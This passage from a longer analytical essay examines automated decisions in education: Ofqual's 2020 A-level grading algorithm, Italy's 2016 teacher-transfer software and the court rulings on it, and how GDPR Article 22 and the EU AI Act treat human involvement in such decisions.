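| Selective state school | 36.0 | 37.2 | 1.2 |
| Sixth-form or further education college | 20.5 | 20.8 | 0.3 |

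The figure for independent schools caused much of the anger, and Computer Weekly reported that the equality commission had intervened publicly. Small classes are a likely reason for that figure. Relative to their 2019 figures, however, independent schools and comprehensives both gained about 10 per cent. Colleges, which tend to teach large groups, clearly fared worst, gaining almost nothing.

The pattern by social background depends on which results are compared. Ofqual compared 2020 with earlier years and found no sign that the process had widened the gap between richer and poorer students. The share of grades at C or above rose from 72.6 to 74.6 per cent among students from the poorest third of neighbourhoods, and from 80.3 to 81.0 per cent among those from the richest third. Critics expected the model to disadvantage students from poorer areas who had strong GCSEs, but among students with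 strong GCSEs the share of grades at A or above rose by almost the same amount in both groups.

But poorer students lost more relative to their teachers' predictions. Their share of grades at C or above fell by about 10 percentage points, against about 8 for the richest third. This may be partly because teachers overestimate disadvantaged students more often, as some of the research Ofqual reviewed suggests. The two findings are compatible, and neither shows much about individuals. A very able student at a school with poor past results could get an unfair grade while the average for students like her went up.

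### The case for lowering them

Ofqual had good reason not to accept the teachers' predictions as they stood. They would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent, and the share at A or above from 25.2 to 37.7 per cent. The share at A or above normally changes by about one percentage point a year. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted what a student should be able to achieve, without allowing for some students having a bad day. This is a humane way to judge a student, but it inflates national results when most teachers do it.

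Schools also differed in how they made their predictions. Some told teachers to start from the school's past results, or had managers adjust the grades afterwards to match them, while others did neither. Using the predictions unadjusted would favour students whose schools had predicted generously.

Ofqual also tested the model on 2019 data. When it excluded schools with fewer than ten entrants, the model came within one grade for more than 90 per cent of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual considered this accuracy broadly comparable to the consistency of normal marking. But the test assumed that schools' rank orders were correct, which nobody could check in 2020. Priya also had no script that another examiner could reread, as there would be with an ordinary marking error.

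### Appeals and withdrawal

Priya could not appeal against her rank or her teacher's prediction, and she could not appeal to the exam board herself. Her school could appeal if someone had used the wrong data or failed to follow the procedure, or if it could show that its past results were a poor guide, for example because the school had changed substantially. It could not appeal just because it believed a student deserved a better grade. Priya could take an exam in the autumn, but most university courses would have started by then.

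Statewatch's *UK legal action threatened over algorithm used to grade teenagers exams* (2020) contains a press release that Foxglove, a digital-rights group, issued the day before the results. Foxglove threatened to take Ofqual to court, arguing that the model graded schools instead of students. Williamson had just promised that students could use mock exam results in appeals. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on Saturday 15 August and withdrew them within hours. On Monday 17 August, Ofqual and the government abandoned the model and gave students their teachers' grades. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), students in the end received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated grade.

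Priya got her A, and the student at the bottom of her class passed. But the withdrawal didn't make the grades fair between schools. A student whose school had lowered its predictions to fit its past results kept the lower prediction, while one whose school had ignored those results kept a higher one.

### Human input without human control

Ofqual maintained that applying the model involved no automated decision-making because "teachers and exam board officers are involved in decisions on calculated grades". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reported this position in a statement that Decision Marketing's *ICO whacked for ‘pathetic’ response to A-level outrage* reproduces. Ofqual's position mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection law that then applied in the UK, restricts significant decisions made solely by automated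 means.

In its statement, the ICO did not say whether Ofqual was right. It said that personal data has to be used fairly even where a decision isn't automated, and that it would keep discussing any concerns with Ofqual. Information Rights and Wrongs' *A-levels and data protection* (2020) called the statement "rather odd", because Ofqual's own privacy assessment had described the process as partly automated. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons thought the amount of human intervention, first by teachers and exam boards and later through appeals, could settle the question.

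Teachers ranked the students in each class, and this ranking decided which student got which of the available grades. But they made their judgements in May and June without knowing what those grades would be, because Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* delayed publication of the model's precise details until results day. Some class teachers told Ofqual that they never saw the final grades and ranks their school submitted. Even a teacher who knew the formula could have got Priya an A only by ranking her first, which would have moved the student above her down to a B.

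Exam board staff ran the calculations and had to check that they had followed the procedure. But none of the nine steps in Ofqual's description of the core model has anyone asking whether a particular student's result was right. For Priya, the grid code is [2,4,4,1]:

- Sensing is a 2 because teachers supplied the ranks and predictions, and the boards' systems supplied past results and GCSE records.
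- Processing is a 4 because the formula turned this information into a grade, and nobody reviewed the grade before it became final.
- Acting is a 4 because the boards issued the calculated grades without any person deciding whether to release each one.
- Learning is a 1 because the model did not revise itself. People designed it, and people withdrew it.

The 4 for processing is debatable because ranking students takes judgement. Someone who counts ranking as part of processing could give that task a 2. That would be fair to the teachers' work, but it would hide that they had no say in the final step. In a class of three, by contrast, processing was close to a 1 because the teacher's predicted grade became the result.

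Teachers gave the model information it could not have worked without, but this did not give them control of the result. To control Priya's B, someone would have had to see it before it was final, have evidence about her work, and be able to change the grade. The people whose marks train the scoring engine in Texas are in a similar position to her teacher. They influence the marks of children they never assess, but this doesn't mean a person has marked those children's essays.

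Reviewing all 280,000 lowered grades would have been very hard in the time available, but the boards might have reviewed the worst cases. Reviewing the roughly 25,000 grades that fell by two or more would have taken about 12,500 hours at half an hour each, or 80 people working full-time for four weeks. The reviewers would have had to rely on mock exams and coursework of uneven quality, and schools with more staff would probably have argued their cases better. Priya, whose grade fell by only one, would still have had no review. But the reviews could have caught results that the model had plainly got wrong.

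### Who answered for the grades

The formula was fixed and people had chosen every part of it, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes. But each person could explain only one part of how a grade was decided. Priya's teacher could say why he ranked her second, and the exam board could show her the arithmetic. Ofqual could defend the formula, but Williamson had given the instruction to keep grades close to those of previous years.

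Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, resigned on 25 August. The next day, still within a fortnight of the results, the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education, would leave because the prime minister, Boris Johnson, wanted new leadership there. Williamson, the minister who had cancelled the exams and set the target for grades, kept his job until September 2021.

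In July, before the results, the House of Commons Education Committee had warned that calculated grades could disadvantage poorer students, those from some ethnic minorities and those with special educational needs. It had also urged Ofqual to publish the model, which would have let schools and statisticians examine it while it could still be changed. In September, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told the committee that it had been a fundamental mistake to believe the public would accept such a system. He also said that Ofqual had first advised the government to hold exams with social distancing, and that Williamson had decided on calculated grades without consulting it further.

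This is a reasonable defence against the charge that Ofqual chose the policy. It is a weaker defence of the design, because the direction didn't stop Ofqual from publishing the formula earlier, allowing wider appeals or arranging for someone to look at extreme results.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, reviewed the models used in all four countries of the UK. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR’s review of the use of models* explains that the society had asked for the review after the regulators abandoned their algorithms. In *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, published in March 2021, the office found that the teams involved had acted with integrity, but that it would have been hard to win public confidence with any model in those circumstances. Whittaker's *Watchdog fears public bodies will avoid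 statistical models following exam grading backlash* reports the office's concern that public bodies would now be less willing to use such models. The review did not cover individual students' results or whether calculated grades had been the right policy, the two matters on which Priya was most likely to want an answer.

Even statistics on the adjustments to A-level grades were hard to get. A year after the results, ICO's *Decision notice* (2021) ordered Ofqual to release figures that someone had requested under freedom of information law. The ICO accepted that disclosure might interfere with Ofqual's work but decided that the public interest in disclosure was greater. The order then went to appeal.

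## Italy's automatic assignment of teachers to schools

In the summer of 2016, Italy's education ministry used software to assign teachers to posts across the country. It withheld the source code until a court ordered its release in 2017, whereas Ofqual published its grading formula on the day students got their results. The teachers' lawsuits led to detailed rulings on what a public body must explain when it uses software to make decisions, and what its officials must be able to do about the results.

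### How the software chose a post

The Buona Scuola ("Good School") reform, a law passed in July 2015, set up a national hiring plan for teachers. Many recruits got a provisional post for a year and then had to enter the 2016 transfer round for a longer-term one. They ranked the areas within provinces where they wanted to work. If a teacher's list was incomplete, the ministry could fill in the rest, so she might be assigned to an area she had never named.

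The software processed applicants in four phases, A to D, according to *Memoria difensiva per la parte convenuta*, a defence that the ministry's Lombardy office (Ufficio Scolastico Regionale per la Lombardia) filed in one of the lawsuits. Phase A covered moves within a province. Phase B covered moves between provinces by teachers hired before the reform, and also placed recruits who had passed a 2012 competition. Phase C placed recruits from the old waiting lists. Within each phase, some applicants had priority, such as disabled teachers and people caring for a relative. The software ranked the rest by points and broke ties in favour of the older teacher.

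One phase C applicant, a maths and physics teacher, lived in the province of Messina, in Sicily, with two small children. She listed 100 areas, beginning with Sicily and then Calabria, where her husband worked. In August she learned that she had been assigned to an area in the province of Naples that wasn't on her list. At least three colleagues from phase D, which came after hers, got areas near the top of her list, some with fewer points than she had. The ministry didn't appear in court to explain the assignments. Tribunale di Napoli (2017) found that the ministry had broken its own rules on phases and points, and ordered it to reconsider her ahead of those colleagues.

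Not all of these complaints involved a mistake. In the Lombardy case, a primary teacher with a provisional post in Naples had to move to the province of Cremona, in the north, while four colleagues got places she wanted. The ministry replied that two of them had come through the 2012 competition and the other two had moved to posts for specialist English teachers. It also said she had accepted the risk of a distant post when she signed her contract.

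### How a teacher with fewer points can get the better post

Suppose Anna has 90 points, Bruno 80 and Carla 70, and there is one post each in Bari, Lecce and Milan. Anna and Bruno want Bari first, then Lecce, then Milan. Carla wants Lecce first, then Bari, then Milan. The result depends on the order in which the software deals with them. (The example is invented.)

| Order of processing | Anna (90) | Bruno (80) | Carla (70) |
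|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first, in a single group | Bari | Lecce | Milan |
| Carla's group before the others | Bari | Milan | Lecce |
| Carla's group after the others, with the Lecce post opening in between | Bari | Milan | Lecce |
| Everyone's first preference before anyone's second | Bari | Milan | Lecce |

Bruno has more points than Carla, but he gets the post he wanted only under the first procedure. The second procedure resembles the 2016 transfers, in which a competition recruit in phase B could go ahead of a waiting-list recruit with more points. The third resembles the 2015 hiring round, which had its own phases B and C. Teachers with enough points to get a job in phase B had to take one in a distant province. A few weeks later, in phase C, the ministry filled extra posts near those teachers' homes with lower-ranked teachers.

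The ministry says it used the fourth procedure to handle preferences in 2015. Under the agreement for 2016, the ranking would be drawn up "for each preference", which is less clear. But the order of preferences still seems to have mattered, because the ministry pointed out in its defence that the primary teacher's seventh and eighth choices might have been the four colleagues' first choices.

If so, teachers needed to know the procedure before they filled in their lists. Under the fourth procedure, Bruno lost Lecce because he honestly listed Bari as his first choice. If he had put Lecce first, his 80 points would have beaten Carla's 70.

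The results show Bruno only that he is in Milan and Carla is in Lecce. Any of three procedures, or a programming error, could have produced this outcome. His higher score doesn't prove that the assignment was wrong. According to Unid Professional's *Procedura mobilità docenti*, Italy's Court of Cassation has held that the transfer rules could lawfully give weight to something other than points. To find out whether he has a case, Bruno needs to know which procedure the software followed and whether it did so correctly.

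### The fight over the source code

The teachers' union Gilda asked the ministry for the algorithm. In September 2016 the ministry handed over a description written by HPE Services, the company that had built the software, but refused to release the source code. It argued that the code was not an administrative document and that copyright protected it.

The regional administrative court in Rome, TAR Lazio (2017), ruled for the union. It reasoned that the software was in effect the administrative decision, because the algorithm alone determined each teacher's post. People affected by a decision may see the documents behind it. The court also found that reading and copying the code to defend its members would not infringe copyright, which protects the owner's right to make money from the program. The company's description of the program was not enough, even though the court accepted that an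 ordinary citizen could follow it, because it came from one side of the dispute and only the code could reveal a programming error. Teachers who couldn't read the code could hire someone to read it for them.

Four engineers examined the assignment program for the union Gilda, and Molise Tabloid published the union's account of their findings. The program used COBOL, a very old programming language, for phase A and C for the rest. The engineers found it needlessly long for a fairly simple task. Some lines of code and the documentation of the database were missing, and the engineers couldn't tell whether the ministry or the company had prepared the data and run the program.

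The union said the report left little doubt that the algorithm had caused the wrong assignments. The findings support only the weaker claim that the code was messy and therefore more likely to contain mistakes. The engineers said that gaps made a complete check impossible, so they could hardly have traced a particular teacher's posting to a particular fault. Access to the code therefore gave Bruno less than the court had intended.

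### The code for the 2016 transfers

TAR Lazio's description of the procedure fits the grid code [4,4,4,1]:

- Sensing is a 4 because, on the court's account, the gathering of data took place within the algorithm.
- Processing is a 4 because the program matched teachers to areas and no official reviewed the match.
- Acting is a 4 because the program's result was the transfer.
- Learning is a 1 because people changed the rules. UIL Scuola's *Mobilità 2017* (2017), a union's guide for teachers, says that the next round had a single phase for each level of school and a different order of moves.

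The 4 for sensing is probably too high. A 3 would be better because, according to the ministry's Lombardy defence, a provincial office had to validate each application. The 4 for acting applies only to the choice of area. Within each area, local offices assigned the remaining schools, in order of points, to teachers who had not received or accepted an offer (Ufficio Scolastico di Treviso, 2016). These offices could affect how far a teacher in Naples had to commute, but they could not move her back to Sicily.

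### Two courts disagree about automation

In 2017 TAR Lazio did not object in principle to automating the transfers, because the rules left officials no discretion. Its later rulings were much harsher. In May 2019, TAR Lazio's *No all’utilizzo di algoritmi nei procedimenti amministrativi* (2019) repeated the reasoning of a 2018 decision and annulled the transfers of the teachers who had sued. The court held that the size or complexity of a procedure never justifies the state in handing it to an "impersonal" mechanism that can't assess individual cases. It also said that without stated reasons, neither the teacher nor, later, the judge can follow how the ministry reached its decision.

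Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato (Council of State), had taken a different view seven weeks earlier. Its judgment 2270 (Consiglio di Stato, 2019) concerned teachers hired in phase B of the 2015 plan, some of whom had ended up hundreds of kilometres from home. The court said the state should generally be encouraged to use software for large, repetitive tasks with objective criteria, because software is faster and rules out carelessness or bad faith by the official handling the file. But it said the rule inside the program is still an administrative rule made by people. The ministry must therefore be able to explain it in legal terms that citizens and judges can understand, and a judge must be able to review all of it, including the data.

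The court still ruled for the teachers. It found that the ministry had not made clear how the algorithm assigned the posts, and that this was enough to invalidate the procedure. It also found that the results appeared to conflict with the law on preferences. The court had earlier ordered officials to look beyond "computer automatisms", and by 2018 they had already found the teachers more suitable posts.

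Both courts ruled against the ministry, but TAR Lazio would object even to a program that worked perfectly and that everyone could inspect, because nobody would have considered the individual teacher. The Consiglio di Stato could accept such a program.

The higher court's position is more convincing for this kind of decision. If the rules rank 80 points above 70, an official who sorts the files by hand should get the same result as the program. The rules already gave priority for disability and caring duties, so the program could take account of those too. But TAR Lazio was right that the size of a procedure doesn't excuse the state from giving reasons. Its position is also stronger where the rules leave out something important about a person's life, because a program that applies them exactly will not consider it either.

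### The three principles

In December 2019 the higher court ruled on the 2016 transfers themselves. The ministry had appealed against one of TAR Lazio's 2018 judgments, arguing that the algorithm was simply its rules in mathematical form. Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) replied that a public body has to prove this and can't just assume it. The judgment sets out three principles, which the court drew mainly from European data protection law:

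1. Knowability. People have a right to know that an automated process is making a decision about them, and to receive meaningful information about its logic. That information has to be understandable. A company that supplies software for public decisions can't use commercial secrecy as an objection, because it accepted the need for transparency when it took on the work.
2. Non-exclusivity. The algorithm must not be the only basis for a decision that significantly affects someone. The process must include a human contribution capable of checking the automated decision and then confirming or rejecting it.
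3. Non-discrimination. Even an algorithm that people can know and understand must not discriminate. The public body should use suitable statistical methods, correct inaccurate data and reduce the risk of error.

The ministry lost on the first point because it had not explained what instructions the program received or how it worked, which the court again treated as enough to invalidate the procedure. The court upheld TAR Lazio's result but not its reasoning. It considered that the 1990 law on administrative procedure could not apply in every detail to algorithms its drafters had not envisaged. It also saw no reason to limit software to decisions that leave officials no discretion.

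The teachers' second complaint was about a rule that kept special-needs teachers in that type of post for five years, which shut them out of the transfers to ordinary posts. The court agreed that this was unequal treatment, and even a program without errors would have applied the rule to all of them.

The second principle seems to be in tension with the April judgment, in which the court praised the absence of human intervention in sorting large numbers of applications. The court repeated much of that praise in December, so it probably didn't expect an official to redo the sorting. It required the authority with legal power over the decision to be able to check whether the result was logical and lawful, and to answer for it. In the grid, processing and acting would become a 3. But the court didn't specify whether an official must check every assignment or only be able to, or whether any check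 must happen before teachers get their results.

### What one official can check

One official can't check every teacher's move in an annual round. MIUR's *Esiti Mobilità Docenti 2023/24* (2023), a ministry slide deck, reports 49,891 successful moves in one round. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 4,160 hours, or two years of full-time work. A hundred officials could do it in just over a week, which might be feasible, since provincial offices already validate the applications.

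Five minutes on each file would still not reveal much. Bruno's file would show his 80 points, his three preferences and a post in Milan, all of which could be correct. The problem is visible only when someone compares his file with Carla's. A useful check would therefore look for every pair of teachers i and j in the same subject for whom

sᵢ > sⱼ and i prefers j's post to his or her own,

where s is the number of points. Among 49,891 teachers there are about 1.2 billion pairs, far too many for people but not for a computer. For each pair that turned up, the ministry would need a reason, such as a different phase or a priority for disability. Officials could examine the pairs that had none. The maths teacher from Messina would have been on that list, along with the colleagues who overtook her.

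With such a list, one official could reasonably take charge of the check. She could also run the program on small invented cases with known answers, such as the one above, before using it on real teachers. But someone independent of the supplier would need to write the search, or the same misreading of the rules might appear in both programs.

Rejecting a result is harder than finding a fault. If Bruno gets Lecce, Carla has to move, and she may have rented a flat there by September. In the Lombardy case, the ministry asked the judge to bring in the teachers who held the disputed posts, because a ruling could affect them too. An official who can undo assignments only one at a time may hesitate to do so. The official would have more power in practice if she could stop the whole round before the results went out, correct the program and run it again.

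### Rulings and disputes since then

Courts have applied the transparency principle beyond the transfers. TAR Lazio's *Sì al diritto di accesso all'algoritmo di calcolo del software* (2019) gave access to the source code of the software that ran the written exam for new head teachers. Lawsuits over the 2016 transfers also continued for years. In a case a teacher brought in 2021, Tribunale di Bari (2023) held that a procedure isn't lawful merely because the ministry entrusted it to an artificial intelligence system, and that someone has to show the system worked according to lawful criteria. A court in nearby Trani had ruled the same way in January of that year.

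This helps teachers more than access to the code does, because Bruno doesn't have to find the faulty line himself. *Considerazioni sul procedimento di reclutamento algoritmico*, an article on recruitment by algorithm, likewise argues that access to source code is not enough for transparency.

Public bodies can still make such proof difficult through the contracts they sign. Italian law requires them to acquire ownership of software written for them where possible, but they can license a commercial product instead for technical or financial reasons. Benelli (2025) notes that the supplier then keeps its rights over the source code and may refuse access to protect trade secrets. That is hard to reconcile with the 2019 judgment, in which the court gave commercial secrecy no weight. A ministry that wants to be able to explain its decisions would have to settle the question of access to the source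 code before choosing a supplier.

Supply teachers, who fill temporary posts, have since made a similar complaint about the software that assigns them. A teacher may get nothing in one round because none of the schools on her list has a vacancy. When vacancies open there later, they can go to colleagues with fewer points, because the software continues down the ranking without returning to her. This is the third procedure in the table, except that Bruno ends up with no post instead of one in Milan. If the rules say that a teacher who gets nothing has used up her turn, the program may be applying them correctly, in which case her complaint is against the people who wrote them.

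## What the law counts as a human decision

The Italian court's principle of non-exclusivity and Ofqual's claim that the 2020 grades were not automated decisions both draw on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Whether that article applies depends largely on whether a person took part in the decision. The EU's AI Act regulates software mainly by its purpose, and a university can't avoid its duties under the Act simply by adding a person to the process.

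### Article 22 of the GDPR

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that Article 22 applies only when three conditions all hold:

1. There is a decision about a person. The court reads this word broadly.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone or predict, for example, her behaviour or reliability.
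3. The decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way.

The article is worded as a right, but the court treats it as a prohibition in principle, so a university can break it even if no student objects. A fully automated decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has given explicit consent. Even then, she must be able to get a human to intervene, give her view and contest the result. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, face stricter limits.

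The GDPR's exceptions allowing fully automated decisions are hard to apply to education. A student who would lose her place by refusing has hardly consented freely. A private university might argue that its contract with her requires automation, but it would have to explain why its staff couldn't decide. Public institutions would more naturally rely on a law, which must include safeguards against errors and discrimination. For schools, there is also the GDPR's preamble, which says that such measures should not concern a child. The preamble is a guide to interpretation, not a rule, but it would make a fully automated decision about a 13-year-old hard to defend.

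Article 22 is aimed at systems rated 4 on the grid for both processing and acting. It gives institutions an obvious reason to add a person somewhere in the procedure and classify the result as a 3.

### When a score is already the decision

The 2023 judgment makes that harder. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, and it told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

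The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also pointed out that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had worked it out.

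Suppose a software company gives Sofia, a second-year student in the EU, a score of 34 out of 100 for her chance of finishing her degree. Whether the score counts as a decision depends on what her university does with it.

| Use of the score | Would Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|
| An adviser reads Sofia's file, phones her and decides what help to offer | Probably not. The adviser makes the judgement, and a phone call is not a significant effect |
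| A registrar keeps nearly everyone below 40 out of an advanced module, after a glance at each file | Probably yes. The score settles the matter in almost all cases, and the module may affect her degree |
| Software gives tutoring to the 100 students with the lowest scores, and Sofia is 101st | Unclear. Nobody reviews the list, but a court would have to decide whether missing the tutoring affects her significantly |

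These answers extend a ruling about credit to education, which no judgment cited here has done. The ruling's reasoning best fits the registrar's case, because the company and the university could each send Sofia to the other for an explanation. If the university's own statisticians produced the score, that problem would not arise, but the registrar's glance might still be too slight to count as a human decision.

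The court gave no percentage for "strongly", and the rate at which staff follow a score is a poor measure of its influence. Suppose 200 students score below 40 and the registrar keeps 194 of them (97 per cent) out of the module. Perhaps the score is very good and a careful reader of the files would have agreed with it. But if colleagues who read the same files without the scores would have kept out only 130, seeing the score has added 64 exclusions. This comparison shows how much the score influenced the registrar, and a university could make it with a sample of files.

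Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that a scoring company has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not yet know how its customers will use the scores. The same score can be a decision for one customer and only background for another. The article suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision. For dropout scores that could go too far, because a university might then need a special legal basis just to list students for a friendly phone call. A contract that limits how the university may use the score and requires the company to help explain it would deal with much of the problem.

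### What an explanation has to contain

People affected by an automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, a case in which a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

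The judgment, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires the body in charge of the data to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so a general brochure about how scoring works would not be enough. Nor would a formula too complicated for the person to follow. The court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might help. Sofia might learn that her score was 34 because she missed two of her first three assignments, and that it would have been 52 if she had missed only one. She could then point out that she had handed in one of those two on paper.

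The company may still object that this would reveal trade secrets. In that case, according to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, it has to give the disputed material to the competent authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. Unlike the Italian teachers' union, which won the source code, Sofia might never see the code behind her score. But the gaps the union's engineers found suggest that she would get more from a clear account of her own case than from the code.

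In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new text would turn the right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also state that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. A private university could then automate a decision without first showing that its staff couldn't make it. The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026 and amends the AI Act.

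### The four high-risk uses in education

The AI Act sorts systems by risk and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains, with many examples, how to tell whether a system is high-risk. The Commission published the draft in May 2026. As of 20 November, it had not adopted a final version, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Even if adopted, the guidelines would not be binding, since only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

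The Act lists four high-risk uses in education. The examples in the table come from the draft.

| Use | Example inside the category | Example outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions or courses | Software that assigns children to schools by address, siblings and available places | A chatbot that answers questions about how to apply |
| Evaluating learning outcomes | Software that proposes grades for exams that count towards a final mark | A tool that corrects a learner's pronunciation and plays no part in grading |
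| Assessing what level of education someone should get | A classifier that recommends a placement for a child with special needs | Course suggestions that a student requests for herself |
| Monitoring and detecting cheating during tests | Online proctoring with face recognition and keystroke analysis | A plagiarism check on homework |

The high-risk duties apply to these uses from 2 December 2027. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, but there is no such standard yet for human oversight.

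Many systems already in use will have longer to comply. The Legal 500 explains that a system on the market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. If public universities count as public authorities, their students could sit exams under an old proctoring program without the protection of these duties until 2030, and students at private universities might wait longer.

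The draft limits the second category to assessment that counts towards a grade or qualification. Adaptive learning software, tutoring programs and learning analytics that "provide insights to teachers" fall outside it, because they support learning without making final decisions. A maths tutoring program like the one Leo used would therefore not normally be high-risk, but it would become so if his teacher used its end-of-unit reports to help decide his grade.

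An early-warning system that only alerts advisers seems to fall outside the high-risk duties too, however inaccurate or biased its alerts are. This result is reasonable if an alert leads only to a phone call, but less so if, as in Wisconsin, a label can follow a child to a new school. Under the draft, the duties depend on what the software decides about a pupil's path, but a label can influence how teachers treat a pupil without deciding anything.

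AI-text detectors probably fall outside the rules as well. The fourth category covers only tests, which in the draft means supervised situations such as written or oral exams. It excludes plagiarism checks on essays that students have already submitted, and running those essays through a detector is very similar. The draft treats plagiarism checks differently from exams because they involve no live monitoring. That is a good reason to worry less about privacy, but it has little to do with whether an accusation is right, and a false flag on an essay can harm a student as much as one in an exam.

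Since February 2025, a separate rule in the Act has prohibited software that infers emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban could cover a proctoring program that infers from a student's face whether she is nervous.

The Act also applies only to AI, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. A program that carries out rules people have written may not qualify, so the software that assigned Italian teachers might fall outside the Act despite its effect on their lives. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers automated processing of any kind.

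### Provider, deployer and overseer

The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For exam-scoring software, the provider is usually a company and the deployer a school or exam board.

The provider has to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and make it keep records. It must also write instructions for the deployer and design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 14 describes what the people overseeing it must be able to do:

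- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system or stop it.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the system's instructions, monitor its performance and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. If such a decision significantly harms someone, Article 86 entitles them to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision.

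This is closer to Bovens's idea of accountability than anything in Danaher's grid, because it specifies both which body has to explain and who can ask it to. It also partly addresses the problem of the tutor with 300 risk ratings and an "approve" button. If those ratings were part of a high-risk system, the company would have to give her output she could interpret, and the university would have to give her authority and support. The Act doesn't specify how much time the university must give her for each rating.

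A university can also become a provider without writing any software. Under Article 25, it becomes one if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a company sells a dashboard to help tutors notice students in trouble, and Sofia's university starts using it to decide who may take the advanced module. The university has changed the dashboard's purpose and may have to meet the provider's duties, including producing documentation that it probably can't produce without the company's help.

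The European Commission says in the draft's general principles that a company can't avoid the duties just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or advertising promote them. If a company presents a general-purpose chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out grading, the draft would treat grading as one of the chatbot's intended uses.

### The four exemptions

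A person's involvement doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk group. The European Commission says that the classification depends on the system's purpose, and that high-risk systems must have human oversight. Essay-scoring software is therefore high-risk whether a teacher checks every mark (a 3 for processing) or none (a 4).

However, Article 6(3) exempts systems that play a small enough part in a decision. The four kinds it lists form a legal version of the spectrum between human and automated work. The last column below applies Danaher's grid, which the Commission doesn't use.

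| Exemption | Example in the draft | Place in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Working out a pupil's average from marks and weights that are already fixed | A 4 for one step of arithmetic, with the teacher making the final evaluation |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording | A 2 in which the person goes first |
| Detecting patterns in past human decisions | Pointing out that a teacher has suddenly marked one group much lower than before | A 2 for learning, because people review the results |
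| Preparing for an assessment | Drafting questions that help a teacher assess whether a student is ready for a course | A 2 in which the software goes first but doesn't judge |

The draft interprets each of these narrowly. Sorting applications by the year group a child has applied for is procedural, but ranking them, or marking documents as "useful" and "less useful", is not, because it involves a value judgement. Software can improve a teacher's work by clarifying it, but not by offering a substantially different answer. It can prepare a decision by supplying general information, but not by recommending what to do about a particular student.

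These distinctions are finer than the grid's. The grid would class both software that translates a foreign applicant's certificate and software that rates her application as "shared", as long as a person also takes part. The Act could exempt the translation software but not the rating software. This seems right, because an admissions officer who reads a translation still has to judge the application, while one who sees a rating may simply accept it.

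The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasons before selling the system, and it must also enter the system in a register. Splitting a product into small parts doesn't help it qualify for an exemption, because under the draft, connected parts are assessed together if their joint output materially influences decisions.

A system that falls under one of the listed uses can't claim any of the exemptions if it profiles people. Profiling alone doesn't make a system high-risk. A dashboard that predicts which students will drop out clearly profiles them, but if it only informs advisers, the draft puts it outside the four education uses, so the profiling rule doesn't apply. Once the university uses the same predictions to place students in courses, the system is high-risk and can't be exempt.

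One example in the draft is hard to reconcile with these rules. During an online test, a human proctor sees a student behaving suspiciously and asks an AI system to "confirm or deny his suspicions". The system analyses her keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that her behaviour is consistent with cheating. The Commission would exempt this as an improvement to finished human work. But evaluating a student's behaviour from her personal data looks like profiling, which rules out any exemption. A suspicion is also not finished work, and the system can reverse it by denying it. If the final guidelines keep the example, a company could avoid the high-risk duties by requiring a proctor to press a button before the system analyses a student's behaviour.

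The draft also exempts software that checks a student's identity, on the grounds that a human proctor decides whether the student can continue. The face check used for Robin Pocornie's exams at VU Amsterdam would not fit that description, because the software itself shut her out.

### The tests in Britain and California

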